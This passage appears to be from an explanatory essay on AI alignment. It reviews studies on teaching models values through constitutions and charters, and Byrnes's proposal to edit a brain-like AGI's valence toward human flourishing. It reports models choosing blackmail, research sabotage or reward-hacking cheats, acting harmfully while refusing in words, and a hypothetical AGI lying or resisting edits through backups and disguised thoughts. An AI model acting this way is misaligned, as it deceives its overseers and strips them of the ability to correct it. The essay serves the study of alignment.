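Anthropic has tried to improve on this by explaining why some conduct is better. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, a long description of the values and character it wants the model to have. The earlier constitution relied on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that thoroughly explaining the company's reasons should make good values more likely.

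Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on examples of good conduct with training on examples that also explained it. Their tests gave a model a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of harmful choices only from 22% to 15%. They then trained it on examples in which the assistant also discussed its values and why it was refusing, and the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets, so the stated reasons probably caused most of the difference.

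The researchers got the same improvement by training on examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These examples were much less like the test and took only about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Claude did not rewrite each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

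None of this tests explanation alone, because the advice itself demonstrates good judgement and the stories show AIs behaving well. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) separates explanation from demonstration more carefully. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading ships. It could follow a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had little work that year, or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter later called for a more expensive crew, the model followed it 90% of the time.

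The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. After this change, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Documents that praised profit were also easy to override, since a similar change reduced profit-seeking from 92% to 46%.

In another test, the documents covered all seven of the charter's rules but the examples demonstrated only five. A model that had seen the documents acted in line with the other two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not. For a smaller model, the documents raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. These gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two rules from the documents, leaving only descriptions. The models had therefore learned something from the descriptions, but much less than from the worked examples.

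The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues attached reasons to good examples and recommend combining the two, while Baines and colleagues tested what happens when examples are missing or contradict the documents. The charter experiments used an invented world, and most were run only once per condition. AI companies may also have better methods than the public ones. Even so, real training data probably contains far more than 164 examples that conflict with a developer's principles.

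### Telling, training and rewarding

A developer can "teach" a model a rule in three ways. The developer can put the rule in a prompt, which the model processes along with the task. This doesn't change the weights, so the rule has no effect once the prompt is gone. The developer can also train the model on text about the rule, which changes the weights and can affect every later conversation. Or the developer can let the model act and reward it for following the rule, which makes whatever behavior earned the reward more likely, even if the model has never processed a statement of the rule.

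Prompts alone don't reliably make a model follow rules. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 often cheated on a programming task, and that instructing it not to cheat made almost no difference. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that act on behalf of patients, agents still breached permission in 29% of the runs in which they had read the rules on consent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that no model complied in every realistic setting. Some models followed a rule almost however it was phrased, while others depended on firm wording and on being told that someone would enforce it.

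A sentence can have opposite effects in a prompt and in training. Kutasov and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, which made it behave worse. But training the model on very good answers placed after that prompt improved its behavior more than training it on the same kind of answers without the prompt. Presumably the model had learned to behave well even when told to be ruthless.

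Descriptions can also change what a model learns from a reward. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) reports an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat for reward began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that this kind of cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned from pretraining to associate cheating with bad character, and that the added line broke this association.

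Rewards can weaken what a model learned from documents, but apparently not always. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their constitution documents survived later training that rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. When OpenAI rewarded success in mathematics and coding, most of the documents' effect faded. Baines and colleagues used either examples or rewards to train models to make choices that fitted both the charter and the profit motive. The charter documents changed a model's later behaviour by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after training with rewards when the model did not reason first. When the model did reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheaper crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

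### When models break norms they state

One of the two charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the other 13%, but they endorsed it about equally often in conversation, so someone who only talked to them could not have told which was which.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between stated values and choices in ten leading models and 47 people. Each answered a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security, tradition and benevolence, then chose what to do in dilemmas taken from Reddit, where each of the four options expressed a different value. The correlation between questionnaire answers and choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, where 1 would be perfect prediction. But some of this gap may come from the test, because someone can value tradition highly and still think a particular dilemma calls for something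 else. The models' choices were also only answers to multiple-choice questions.

Agents that use software tools provide more direct evidence. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised in every run to comply with their rules, but broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined nearly 17,000 cases in which models made substantive use of tools after a harmful request. In 8.57% of them, the model took the harmful action while refusing or objecting in words. The share was about 50% for one model, 1% for several others, and zero for three leading models.

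Reasoning step by step doesn't reliably bring a language model's advice closer to its stated values. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) prompted four models to state which values should guide their advice to a user, then compared those values with the advice the models gave. For three of the four, the advice matched the stated values less well when the model reasoned step by step first.

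These results are consistent with Byrnes's separation of belief from valence, but gaps in training could also explain them. A language model uses the same weights to discuss cheating and to complete a coding task, but it is responding to different text, so training that changes one behaviour may not change the other. Kutasov and colleagues trace Claude 4's misbehaviour to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, which left gaps when the model had to use tools. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a similar result in Anthropic's cheating experiment. After researchers tried to correct the model using human feedback, it behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming tasks. An AI system can therefore praise a norm and break it without having a separate mechanism for valuation.

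### If AGI is a language model

Anthropic's success with its constitution is weak evidence that the same documents would work on a brain-like AGI. They work on Claude because training a model to predict what a good assistant would do also makes the model more likely to act that way. A brain-like AGI trained on them would get better at predicting good assistants, but its motivation would change only if the documents made it think of something it already liked or disliked. The failures are also weak evidence about brain-like AGI. The charter model stopped following the charter after 164 examples, but we can infer little from this about how long a brain would keep a learned liking.

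The most capable AI systems today are language models, and AGI may turn out to be one too. If developers reach AGI by improving language models, they can go on shaping its conduct with text, and the gap between believing that something is good and liking it may never arise in the form Byrnes describes. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that some older worries about alignment do not apply to language models. Its author has become more hopeful over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models, but guesses that only 10–20% of the work of alignment is done.

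Byrnes accepts much of this for current models. He thinks they are generally nice and finds it implausible that they are only pretending, but he doubts that this will last. Human feedback rewards nice behaviour both in a model that will stay nice and in one that will turn on people when it gets the chance. Developers also increasingly reward models for solving problems whose answers a program can check, which favours any method that passes the check, including cheating. Byrnes argues that a language model could reach superintelligence only through far more training of this kind, which would leave the human text with much less influence.

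That would not turn a language model into a brain-like AGI. Rewards in training change the same weights that predict text, so the finished model has no separate part that marks its thoughts as appealing or unappealing. The risk for a language model is that rewards will override what it learned from text, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's experiment. Developers could measure this by training copies of a model on the same constitution, giving each copy a different amount of reward training on unrelated tasks, and comparing how the copies behave when they can gain by breaking the constitution's principles.

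## Editing an AGI to value human flourishing

A brain-like AGI, unlike a language model, would have a valence guess separate from its beliefs, so engineers could try to change what it likes without persuading it of anything. Byrnes suggested this in 2023 as a plan for "mediocre alignment". The engineers would directly raise the valence of the AGI's concept of human flourishing, much as one remark raised the valence of the moon for the moon enthusiast.

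Byrnes used "a good future" to mean only one much better than today's world, and he said he had no plan at all for reaching the best possible one. Editing an AGI to value human flourishing was the least bad plan he knew, and roughly what he would suggest if someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm the next day and people had to act quickly.

### The steps of the plan

The AGI first learns about the world as any capable AGI would, from sources such as books and video. It forms a concept of human flourishing because it needs one to understand people who use the phrase. The plan works only if the world model represents this two-word phrase as a single reusable concept. If the engineers had to raise the valence of "human" and "flourishing" separately, the AGI would also like flourishing weeds to some degree.

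The engineers then look for the pattern of activity that corresponds to this concept. In the simplest method, they show the AGI videos and note which of its artificial neurons become active when a character says "human flourishing". In another version, people mark every second of video that shows a good example of flourishing, and a predictor learns what those moments have in common. Byrnes called this second version lousy. He offered it to a commenter who could see how a simple built-in circuit might detect sugar but not how it could find flourishing in an unlabelled world model.

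Next, the engineers edit the valence guess to give this pattern a very high value. Suppose they set it to 100 and everything else to 0. If the AGI thinks of opening a clinic, and flourishing has a weight of 0.4 in that thought, the thought's valence is 40, so the idea appeals to the AGI. The thought of making paperclips gets 0.

An AGI that likes only one thing may neglect everything else, including charging its battery. It could still think "I'll charge my battery so that I can keep helping people", and if flourishing had a weight of 0.05 in that thought, the total valence would be 5. But it would have to make that connection every time, and Byrnes doubts that any real agent could plan this way. He suggests letting the old valences decay gradually while the learning rule gives new ones to whatever helps people flourish. A to-do list that often led to the thought of flourishing would gain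 a valence of its own, as the voter's new party did, and the AGI would then keep its list without working out why each time.

The same rule could gradually undo the edit. If the thought of flourishing kept leading to neutral thoughts about spreadsheets, its valence would fade like the shopper's trust in verdicts. The engineers would therefore have to hold this value fixed, or keep renewing it, while the others kept changing. In his introductory series, Byrnes considers freezing the learned predictors after training them on the labelled videos. He isn't sure this would work, because the AGI might need more labelled videos as its world model grew.

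### Why human flourishing

Byrnes chose human flourishing as an example and regards the best target as an open question. One alternative is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what an idealised, better-informed humanity would want. But a high valence is useful only if the AGI can tell which plans contain the thing it likes. People can recognise flourishing in a town full of healthy children and busy friends, but Byrnes would have no idea whether a given scenario matched humanity's extrapolated volition. He associates that concept with philosophical blog posts and thought experiments, so an AGI with similar associations might prefer plans that involve discussing it to plans that lead to a good future.

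A commenter proposed replacing "human flourishing" with the total subjective utility of all sentient beings, weighted by how conscious they are. He thought this target was simpler because nobody would have to define a human, and he hoped to make it mathematically exact. Byrnes replied that this target is a complicated thought with several steps, whereas the edit needs a single concept that can have a single value.

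Raising the valence of each part of the phrase separately would not produce the same goal. Suppose "conscious beings" and "happiness" each have a valence of 100 and everything else has 0. In a plan to create a billion conscious beings who suffer, "conscious beings" and "suffering" might each have a weight of 0.5. The plan's valence would then be 50, so the AGI would like it. An AGI that often used the whole phrase might form a single concept for it, but the engineers would have few clear examples to help them find that concept.

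Byrnes pointed out that people can pursue goals without defining them with mathematical exactness. Someone in debt imagines being out of debt, likes the image and makes plans to bring it about, without defining a utility function. This shows that a vague concept can motivate effective action, but it is less reassuring about whether the action will be what someone else had in mind.

Byrnes also considered giving a high valence to the thought "I am being corrigible and helpful", where "corrigible" means willing to accept correction. But videos show other people's conduct, so an AGI that watches Alice deceive Bob may learn to dislike deception by others, which is very different from disliking being deceptive itself. Byrnes would welcome a dislike of being deceptive, but a dislike of deception by others would make him want to shut the AGI down before it escaped and killed everyone. To find the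 pattern for the AGI's own sincere helpfulness, the engineers would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, but it would behave the same way if it were only pretending. Very good interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, might solve this. Byrnes also doubted that a docile helper was the right goal.

Engineers can identify flourishing from other people's lives, which makes the concept easier to find but arguably more dangerous to install as a value. In his introductory series, Byrnes argues that an AGI should mind "I caused harm" much more than "harm happened", because it would then tend to do nothing when in doubt. An AGI that likes flourishing wherever it occurs has a reason to intervene everywhere. If every other valence is 0, it also has no aversion to lying. Suppose it could get a clinic built by lying to a hospital board, and flourishing, with a valence of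 100, has a weight of 0.2 in that thought. The total is 20, so it lies. If lying had kept a valence of −50 and had a weight of 0.5, the total would be −5, and the AGI would look for another way to get the clinic built.

The engineers could therefore edit several concepts, so that the AGI liked flourishing and disliked deception. Byrnes warns against simply adding up the scores, because a huge score on one concept could outweigh terrible scores on all the others. He suggests giving high scores diminishing returns, or requiring a minimum score on each concept. If a plan scored +90 for flourishing and −15 for deception, the sum would be +75. Capping each score at +10 would reduce the sum to −5.

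### Finding the wrong concept

When a character in a video says "human flourishing", the AGI may be thinking not only of flourishing but also of a person saying those words, or of a person saying them in a video. If the engineers raised the valence of the wrong concept, they might get an AGI that wanted as many people as possible to repeat the phrase. Another commenter worried about an AI that confuses happiness with pictures of happy people and covers the world in them.

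Byrnes accepted that this could happen. He proposed checking the pattern before editing its valence, by studying when its neurons are active and what they connect to. To do this, the engineers need situations where some of the possible concepts apply and others don't. The table shows some invented examples.

| What the AGI observes | "Human flourishing" | "Someone saying the words" | "Flourishing in a video" |
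|---|---|---|---|
| A video of a lecturer describing human flourishing | Active | Active | Active |
| A video of a village recovering from famine, in which nobody uses the phrase | Active | Inactive | Active |
| A video of a salesman using the phrase to sell a useless tonic | Weak | Active | Weak |
| Neighbours sharing a meal, seen through a robot's camera | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

The engineers can't separate the first concept from the last one with videos alone. Byrnes thinks it is especially important for the AGI to treat the real world as real and videos as not real. This might require some training in a robot body, which could put a careful developer behind its competitors.

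The engineers might also compare the AGI's world model with one that people can read, such as Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge. If parts of two world models have the same internal structure, they probably describe the same thing. Byrnes is somewhat encouraged that computers can learn to translate between languages without examples of translated text. He still expects the match to be imprecise, with each model lacking some of the other's concepts.

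In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes cautions against relying on interpretability. People might never understand some parts of a world model, such as the many unspoken rules of thumb that a charismatic salesperson uses. The model would also have millions of entries, which would keep changing as the AGI learned. The number is less of a problem for this plan than the changes, since the engineers have to find only one concept and check what it connects to. But a pattern that passed every test last month may have a different meaning now, and if the engineers keep pausing the AGI to check, a less careful firm may overtake them.

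### Editing too late

The engineers can't edit the AGI's concept of human flourishing before the AGI has learned it. If they wait too long, the AGI may be able to stop them. It would judge the proposed edit by what it already likes, and it might make backup copies of itself or disguise its thoughts. Byrnes hopes that an AGI will understand flourishing long before it is both willing and able to resist, and that the engineers can make the edit in between.

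He suggests keeping the AGI isolated from the outside world during this period. Training might also begin with passive learning, in which the AGI only predicts what comes next in its data. An AGI with a world model but no valence would have no motive to resist the edit. However, Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need a curiosity drive early in training, which would give it some likings before the edit. Still, language models learn to use the phrase "human flourishing" competently through prediction alone, so passive learning might be enough to teach this one concept, even to a different kind of system.

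The scenario in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is less favourable. Researchers already have a powerful brain-like AGI that will lie and hide its actions to get reward, and they ask Byrnes what to do. It may be too late to edit that AGI safely. But he also assumes that training from scratch is quick and cheap, so the researchers could start again, edit the new system earlier, and repeatedly test and revise the edit. One commenter pointed out that evolution had no way to pause a person's development at the age of four and edit the brain.

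### Sub-goals that become rivals

Once the AGI has learned to like things that help people flourish, it again likes many things besides flourishing itself. Byrnes points out that the code would contain no basic distinction between means and ends, so the AGI might reflect on its life and decide to pursue one of the means instead of flourishing. He expects a sub-goal to end up with less valence than the goal it serves, and hopes that the AGI will therefore choose flourishing over the sub-goals.

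Under the learning rule, the valence of a sub-goal depends on what the AGI usually thinks of next. If flourishing had a valence of 100, and thoughts of computing power led to thoughts of flourishing 60% of the time and to neutral thoughts otherwise, computing power would settle at a valence of around 60. That could still be enough to determine what the AGI does, because the valence of a plan also depends on the weight of each concept in it. In a plan to buy more computers, computing power might have a weight of 0.8 and flourishing 0.1, for a total of 0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 58. In a plan to open a clinic, flourishing might have a weight of 0.5 and nothing else any valence, for a total of 50. The AGI would then buy the computers, although it likes flourishing more than anything else.

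If the AGI stopped to ask what the computers were for, it would think more about flourishing and might choose the clinic. But if it thought about computers mainly in connection with more computers, it could keep liking them for their own sake, as the moon enthusiast does with the moon after forgetting the speaker. Byrnes says he needs only a weaker result, in which the AGI's other likings don't entirely crush its liking for flourishing. That might be enough for the AGI to leave people some room to live well, but if it always preferred another computer, it would never open the clinic.

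### The paper moon

Byrnes thinks an AGI that likes human flourishing would refuse to change its own beliefs so that it takes "human flourishing" to be another term for hydrogen, even though this might seem an easy way to get what it likes. It would refuse for the same reason that a moon enthusiast wouldn't settle for a paper circle on the ceiling. A universe full of hydrogen is a poor match for the AGI's present concept of flourishing.

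The commenter who raised the examples of synthol and forced smiles thought that this mechanism also protects bad concepts. Suppose someone already believes that the paper circle is the moon, and a friend tells them it isn't. If they accept this, they will have to protect a distant rock instead of a piece of paper in their own home, and they are much more likely to fail. Accepting the correction is bad by their present standard, so they have a motive to reject it.

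The commenter gave the everyday example of "peace and harmony". People who value these in their social groups often just avoid conflict, which makes the conflict harder to resolve. They seldom welcome being told that avoiding conflict is cowardly and gets in the way of peace. An AGI with a shallow concept of flourishing might similarly hide bad news to keep people cheerful, and dismiss anyone who said this wasn't flourishing.

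Byrnes replied by distinguishing two kinds of failure. In the first, the AGI has the wrong target because the engineers meant to raise the valence of human flourishing and instead raised the valence of people saying "human flourishing". In the second, the AGI likes the right thing but acts against it, either because a short-term liking is stronger or because the AGI is ignorant or confused. He interprets the peace-and-harmony case mostly as the result of a stronger short-term liking, perhaps with some confusion. He sees no real human equivalent of a wrong target, because nobody can say what a person was supposed to want.

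The commenter doubted that putting the short term first, predicting badly and valuing the wrong thing are separate failures. In the commenter's example, someone enjoys a burrito from a dubious stall, is ill for the next four hours and no longer wants to eat there. That person made the first two mistakes and perhaps the third. In the commenter's view, they bought the burrito because they had false expectations, and accurate ones would have changed what they wanted.

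The distinction still matters for an AGI, because accurate beliefs help in only one of the cases. An AGI that likes peace may stop avoiding conflict when it learns that avoidance makes conflict worse. An AGI that likes people saying "peace" would not change its plans, because it could foresee all the consequences correctly and still like people saying the word.

The burrito also made the eater ill, and innate drives turned that illness into a dislike. Innate drives correct human likings in this way throughout life, whereas Byrnes designed this plan around a single edit. The commenter thought that attempts to lock in good values would fail and that developers should help an AI's values to mature. He also argued that an AGI clever enough to destroy humanity would be clever enough not to destroy something it might value later. Byrnes was worried about an AGI that releases plagues first and feels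 awful about it afterwards. The commenter's argument depends on the AGI already caring about what it may value later. If the engineers had set everything except flourishing to 0, the AGI would not care about its future values for their own sake.

### Byrnes's verdict

In 2023 Byrnes said he didn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future. He could imagine the AGI preventing people from changing into something beyond today's humans, because "transhuman flourishing" matched its concept of human flourishing less well. In his introductory series, he adds that it might replace real people with an endless version of the computer game *The Sims*, if that matched the concept better than anything it could do with real people. He was cautiously optimistic that the AGI wouldn't engage in mass torture, but thought it might wipe out humanity or bring about a pretty awesome future.

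This made Byrnes more hopeful than some of his colleagues. He understood Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, to be at least 90% confident that an AGI's motivation would end up nowhere near what its developers intended. Byrnes also thought the plan was so obvious that any future developer of brain-like AGI would think of it immediately. By July 2024 he was mildly sceptical of it, though he kept changing his mind.

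In *My AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes describes directly editing what an AGI likes as one of two general approaches to alignment. The other is to design a reward function inspired by human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems that may or may not be solvable. His main concern about editing is that the AGI will keep learning, and its concepts may shift after the edit. He is also unnerved by how alien the resulting motivation would be. No agent like it has ever existed, so people could not use their experience with humans or animals to predict what it would do.

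In *Notes on technical alignment* (2026), Byrnes says he doesn't know how to make a brain-like AGI single-mindedly pursue a complicated goal described in ordinary language, such as what an idealised version of humanity would want. He has ideas only for targets that are simple concepts, are concrete, have an immediate and clear test, or concern people's feelings. "Human flourishing" might qualify as a simple concept, but he knows of no goal that an AGI could pursue single-mindedly without endangering humanity while also helping to protect people from other dangerous AIs. He therefore wants to add motives such as scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness. He thinks these would have to come from pride in being that kind of agent, which in humans grows out of a drive for other people's approval.

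He would still use part of the 2023 method. To give an AGI social drives, programmers need to know which of its concepts correspond to human emotions. He leans towards letting it watch many videos of people, then finding and labelling the emotion concepts it has formed. The labels would allow its innate drives to respond when it was thinking about someone's pleasure or distress, and it could learn its own likings from the rewards that followed.

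## How other people's approval creates likings

Byrnes wants to give an AGI versions of two human drives that respond to other people's feelings, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. He thinks these drives can make a person like something because someone else thinks well of it, as when one remark from an admired person made someone enthusiastic about the moon.

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend feels good and unpleasant to think that a friend feels bad. Approval Reward does the same when the friend's feeling is about oneself. Suppose Bob breaks a friend's vase, and the friend will blame the cat unless Bob owns up. The friend will be equally sad about the vase either way, so Sympathy Reward gives Bob no reason to keep quiet. Approval Reward gives him one, because the friend will be displeased with him if he confesses. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward also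 leads people to help their friends, since a grateful friend thinks well of the helper, and to compete for credit, flatter others and hide mistakes.

### Two ways to become proud of knowing wine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two ways Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" path, the people Bob admires, such as his best friends or favourite celebrities, love wine and are impressed by people who know about it. When Bob talks about wine, his friends enjoy the subject and feel warmly towards him. Bob notices, and Approval Reward makes the moment pleasant. Because he is thinking about wine at the time, his valence guess for wine rises. He is also thinking of himself as someone who knows wine, so that idea becomes appealing too. Later he may enjoy reading about Burgundy even when his friends aren't around.

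This can happen even if Bob doesn't like the taste much, but it requires Approval Reward. If he only wanted his friends to be happy, he could bring them a good bottle without becoming an expert himself.

In the "desire-first" path, Bob loves drinking wine from the start. When he sees an acquaintance, a celebrity or a fictional character praise wine, his good feeling about it spreads to that person. He now admires someone who would think well of him for loving wine, so Approval Reward makes him proud that he does.

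Byrnes thinks a second process may contribute to this path. He knows an eight-year-old who begs him to watch him beat a difficult opponent in a video game. Typically, Byrnes says he doesn't care, watches anyway, and repeats that he doesn't care, and the boy beams and thanks him. Byrnes used to think that such children mistakenly believe other people share their interests. He now leans towards a kind of "cross-talk", in which the boy's own excitement affects how it feels to think of the person watching, whatever he believes about that person. If so, the boy could learn that his audience is bored and still enjoy having one. Byrnes says he is quite uncertain about the details.

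The two paths can combine, but they lead to different results if Bob's friends come to dislike wine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob's thought of going to a wine tasting consists of the taste (weight 0.4), what his friends would think of him (weight 0.4) and the price (weight 0.2, valence −5).

| | Valence of the taste | Valence of friends' opinion | Total now | Total if friends' opinion falls to −4 |
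|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-first Bob | 1 | 8 | +2.6 | −2.2 |
| Desire-first Bob | 8 | 4 | +3.8 | +0.6 |

The person-first Bob stops going, while the desire-first Bob still goes but may avoid mentioning it to his old friends or look for new friends who like wine.

### From a friend's feeling to a reward

The genome can't specify which neurons in Bob's cortex will represent "my friend is impressed by my choice of wine", just as it can't specify the neurons for debt. Byrnes therefore proposes a series of simpler steps that connect this thought to innate circuitry.

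Bob first has to recognise that he is dealing with a person. Innate detectors respond to faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. When they do, Bob pays attention and his physiological arousal rises.

Bob then has to represent what the other person feels. His brain has learned which situations go with which of his own feelings. If losing a game makes him sad, he associates losing with sadness, so when he sees Drew lose, he also associates Drew with sadness. This association may be wrong, and Bob can learn from experience that Drew doesn't mind losing.

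Approval Reward also requires the other person's feeling to be about Bob. Eye contact makes this especially vivid because it increases arousal. Byrnes suggests this could be why embarrassed people look away or cover their faces. Bob can also infer from his world model that the feeling is about him, for example if he knows that his friend is tasting a wine Bob chose.

Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then produce the reward. Its size depends on how aroused Bob is, and its sign depends on whether he regards the other person as a friend or an enemy. A simple formula for this would be

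reward = a × f × e

where *a* is Bob's arousal, from 0 to 1, *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a close friend, and *e* is how good or bad the other person seems to feel about him. If an admired friend is delighted with Bob, with a = 1, f = 1 and e = 6, the reward is 6. If a passing stranger is equally pleased with him, with a = 0.2 and f = 0.1, it is only 0.12. If Bob infuriates an enemy, with a = 0.8, f = −0.5 and e = −6, the reward is +2.4, which would explain why people sometimes enjoy picking fights.

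The first step is the least speculative. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) rejects much of the inborn social machinery that other theorists propose, but accepts that people inherit a tendency to attend to faces and voices. The last step is mostly conjecture. Nobody has found neurons that register whether someone is a friend or an enemy. Byrnes guesses that the hypothalamus has two small groups of them, each suppressing the other, because the neurons for hunger and fullness work that way. He hasn't worked out in detail how a person moves from one category to the other. He also says there was no particular reason to expect one circuit, rather than several, to explain compassion, blame-avoidance and norm-following.

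### Imagined approval

Bob also enjoys reading about wine alone, when no friend is there to approve. Byrnes proposes that this is because just imagining a friend's approval gives people a much fainter version of the same innate reward. He thinks pride often consists of this. For example, someone in baggy jeans feels proud because they briefly imagine how their friends, who like baggy jeans, would react.

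Nobody has measured how often people do this, but Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people did it 10,000 times a day, or about once every six waking seconds, mostly without noticing. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, for example, he feels a strong urge to reread it. He thinks that as he rereads, he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

This habit may affect which desires people regard as their own. Suppose a man likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If his friends admire walkers and find reading embarrassing, he may say he missed his walk because he is addicted to a silly book. If they admire well-read people, he may say he went walking because he was too restless to read. He has the same two desires in both cases, but his friends' views affect which one appeals to him when he pictures himself as others see him.

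Imagined disapproval can also restrain people who know that nobody will find out what they do. Byrnes compares them to someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who is anxious despite knowing the spider can't get out. Similarly, being certain that a secret is safe doesn't immediately remove a person's unease about it.

The imagined observer can be fictional. Byrnes points out that people can care how they would look to a cartoon character, although no plan could win that character's real approval. Skade thought it would be simpler if only real admiration produced innate reward. Skade asked what a brain would gain by rewarding the mere thought of admiration, since people might then daydream about being admired and never do anything admirable. Skade's partial answer was that the world model limits what people can realistically imagine. For example, Bob will find it easier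 to imagine impressing his friends once he knows something about wine.

Byrnes's theory also allows the reward for thoughts to be a side effect. If innate circuits can detect a friend's admiration only through learned predictions, they will respond whenever something triggers those predictions, and a vivid thought can do this, as a real smile can. This argument would fail if the brainstem could recognise a smile directly. The real smile could then be the only innate reward, and Bob would enjoy imagining one because real smiles had often followed such thoughts.

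The two explanations differ most for someone whose only admirer is imaginary. If imagined approval gets all its value from real approval, that value should fade if real approval never comes, as the shopper's trust in verdicts did. On Byrnes's account, each act of imagination supplies a little new reward. Skade accepted that Byrnes's hypothesis better explains how fictional characters shape people's values, though he thinks they usually do so weakly or rarely. He also pointed out that a reader may ask what a character would do, without imagining the character's opinion of them. Byrnes is unsure whether pride can survive for long without some real approval, since people often behave strangely when they have no social contact.

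Byrnes argues that evolution made approval rewarding in itself, rather than leaving people to seek it when they judged it useful, because people often fail to act on what they know. For example, people who can't feel pain are often careless about injuries, even though they know the injuries will harm them later. Someone who only knew that a good reputation was useful might neglect it in the same way.

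### When an admired teacher says "X is good"

Approval Reward explains why merely telling someone that a thing is good can sometimes make them like it. A stranger who said that an even number of belt loops was good didn't make the listener care about belt loops. Suppose a student hears the same words from a teacher she admires. She learns the same kind of fact, but when she puts on trousers with six loops, she can imagine the teacher's approval, and this gives her a reward while she is thinking about the loops.

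Suppose that imagining the teacher's approval sets the actual valence at 3, imagining the stranger's approval sets it at 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After ten such thoughts, the valence guess for even loops is about 2.0 for the teacher's student and 0.07 for the stranger's listener. After 30, the guesses are about 2.9 and 0.1. Both people may be equally sure that the approval was sincere.

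Byrnes used this idea to explain how Skade's keeper, the expert reasoner, might keep valuing whatever a teacher had praised during the course, long after it ended. Whether the teacher had praised a way of thinking, a goal or a virtue, the keeper would still enjoy imagining that people they admired were impressed. Byrnes accepts that this makes cultural norms somewhat arbitrary.

A teacher whom the students don't admire will have much less effect, as was the case with the parents who praised kindness to their 12-year-old daughter. If the student later loses respect for her teacher, she should immediately stop enjoying the thought of his approval. But her liking for even loops may last a while, as the voter's liking for her new party did.

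### Experiments on other people's opinions

In *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) tested whether people's likings change when they learn what others think. They had people rate how attractive women's faces were, then showed them what was supposedly a group's rating of each face. When people rated the faces again, their ratings moved towards the group's. According to *The neuroscience of social conformity*, disagreement with the group increased activity in a frontal region that processes conflict and reduced it in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting reward. Klucharev and colleagues found that this response resembled the error signal in reinforcement learning, and that its size predicted how people later changed their ratings.

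People might have changed their ratings only to fit in. Zaki, Schirmer and Mitchell (2011), in *Social Influence Modulates the Neural Computation of Value*, tested whether people's private liking changed too. They had 14 men rate 180 women's faces from 1 to 7. After most ratings, the man saw a number that he believed was the average rating from several hundred other young men, but a computer had chosen it. The number was 2 or 3 points higher than his own rating for about 30 faces, 2 or 3 points lower for another 30, and the same for about 60. He saw no number for the rest.

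About half an hour later, the men rated all the faces again in a brain scanner, without seeing any group ratings. Zaki and colleagues compared faces that the men had at first found equally attractive. Ratings rose by an average of 0.10 points if the peers had supposedly rated the face higher, and fell by 0.33 if they had rated it lower. The nucleus accumbens and orbitofrontal cortex were also more active for the faces with higher peer ratings. The same regions responded when the men won $2 in a game.

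Zaki and colleagues argue that a man could pretend to agree with his peers but had no clear way to fake this brain activity. They didn't want to rely on anonymous answers, because an analysis of nearly 100 earlier studies had found that people agreed with others just as much when anonymous. The scans suggest that the change was at least partly private. But the nucleus accumbens is in the ventral striatum, which also responds to new and unpleasant things, so activity there doesn't prove that the men liked the faces more.

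Some of the change in experiments like these may have nothing to do with other people. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* addresses this problem. If someone gives a face an unusually low rating on a whim, they will probably rate it higher next time anyway. Faces they rate low are also the most likely to have a group rating higher than their own. Zaki and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing faces with similar first ratings.

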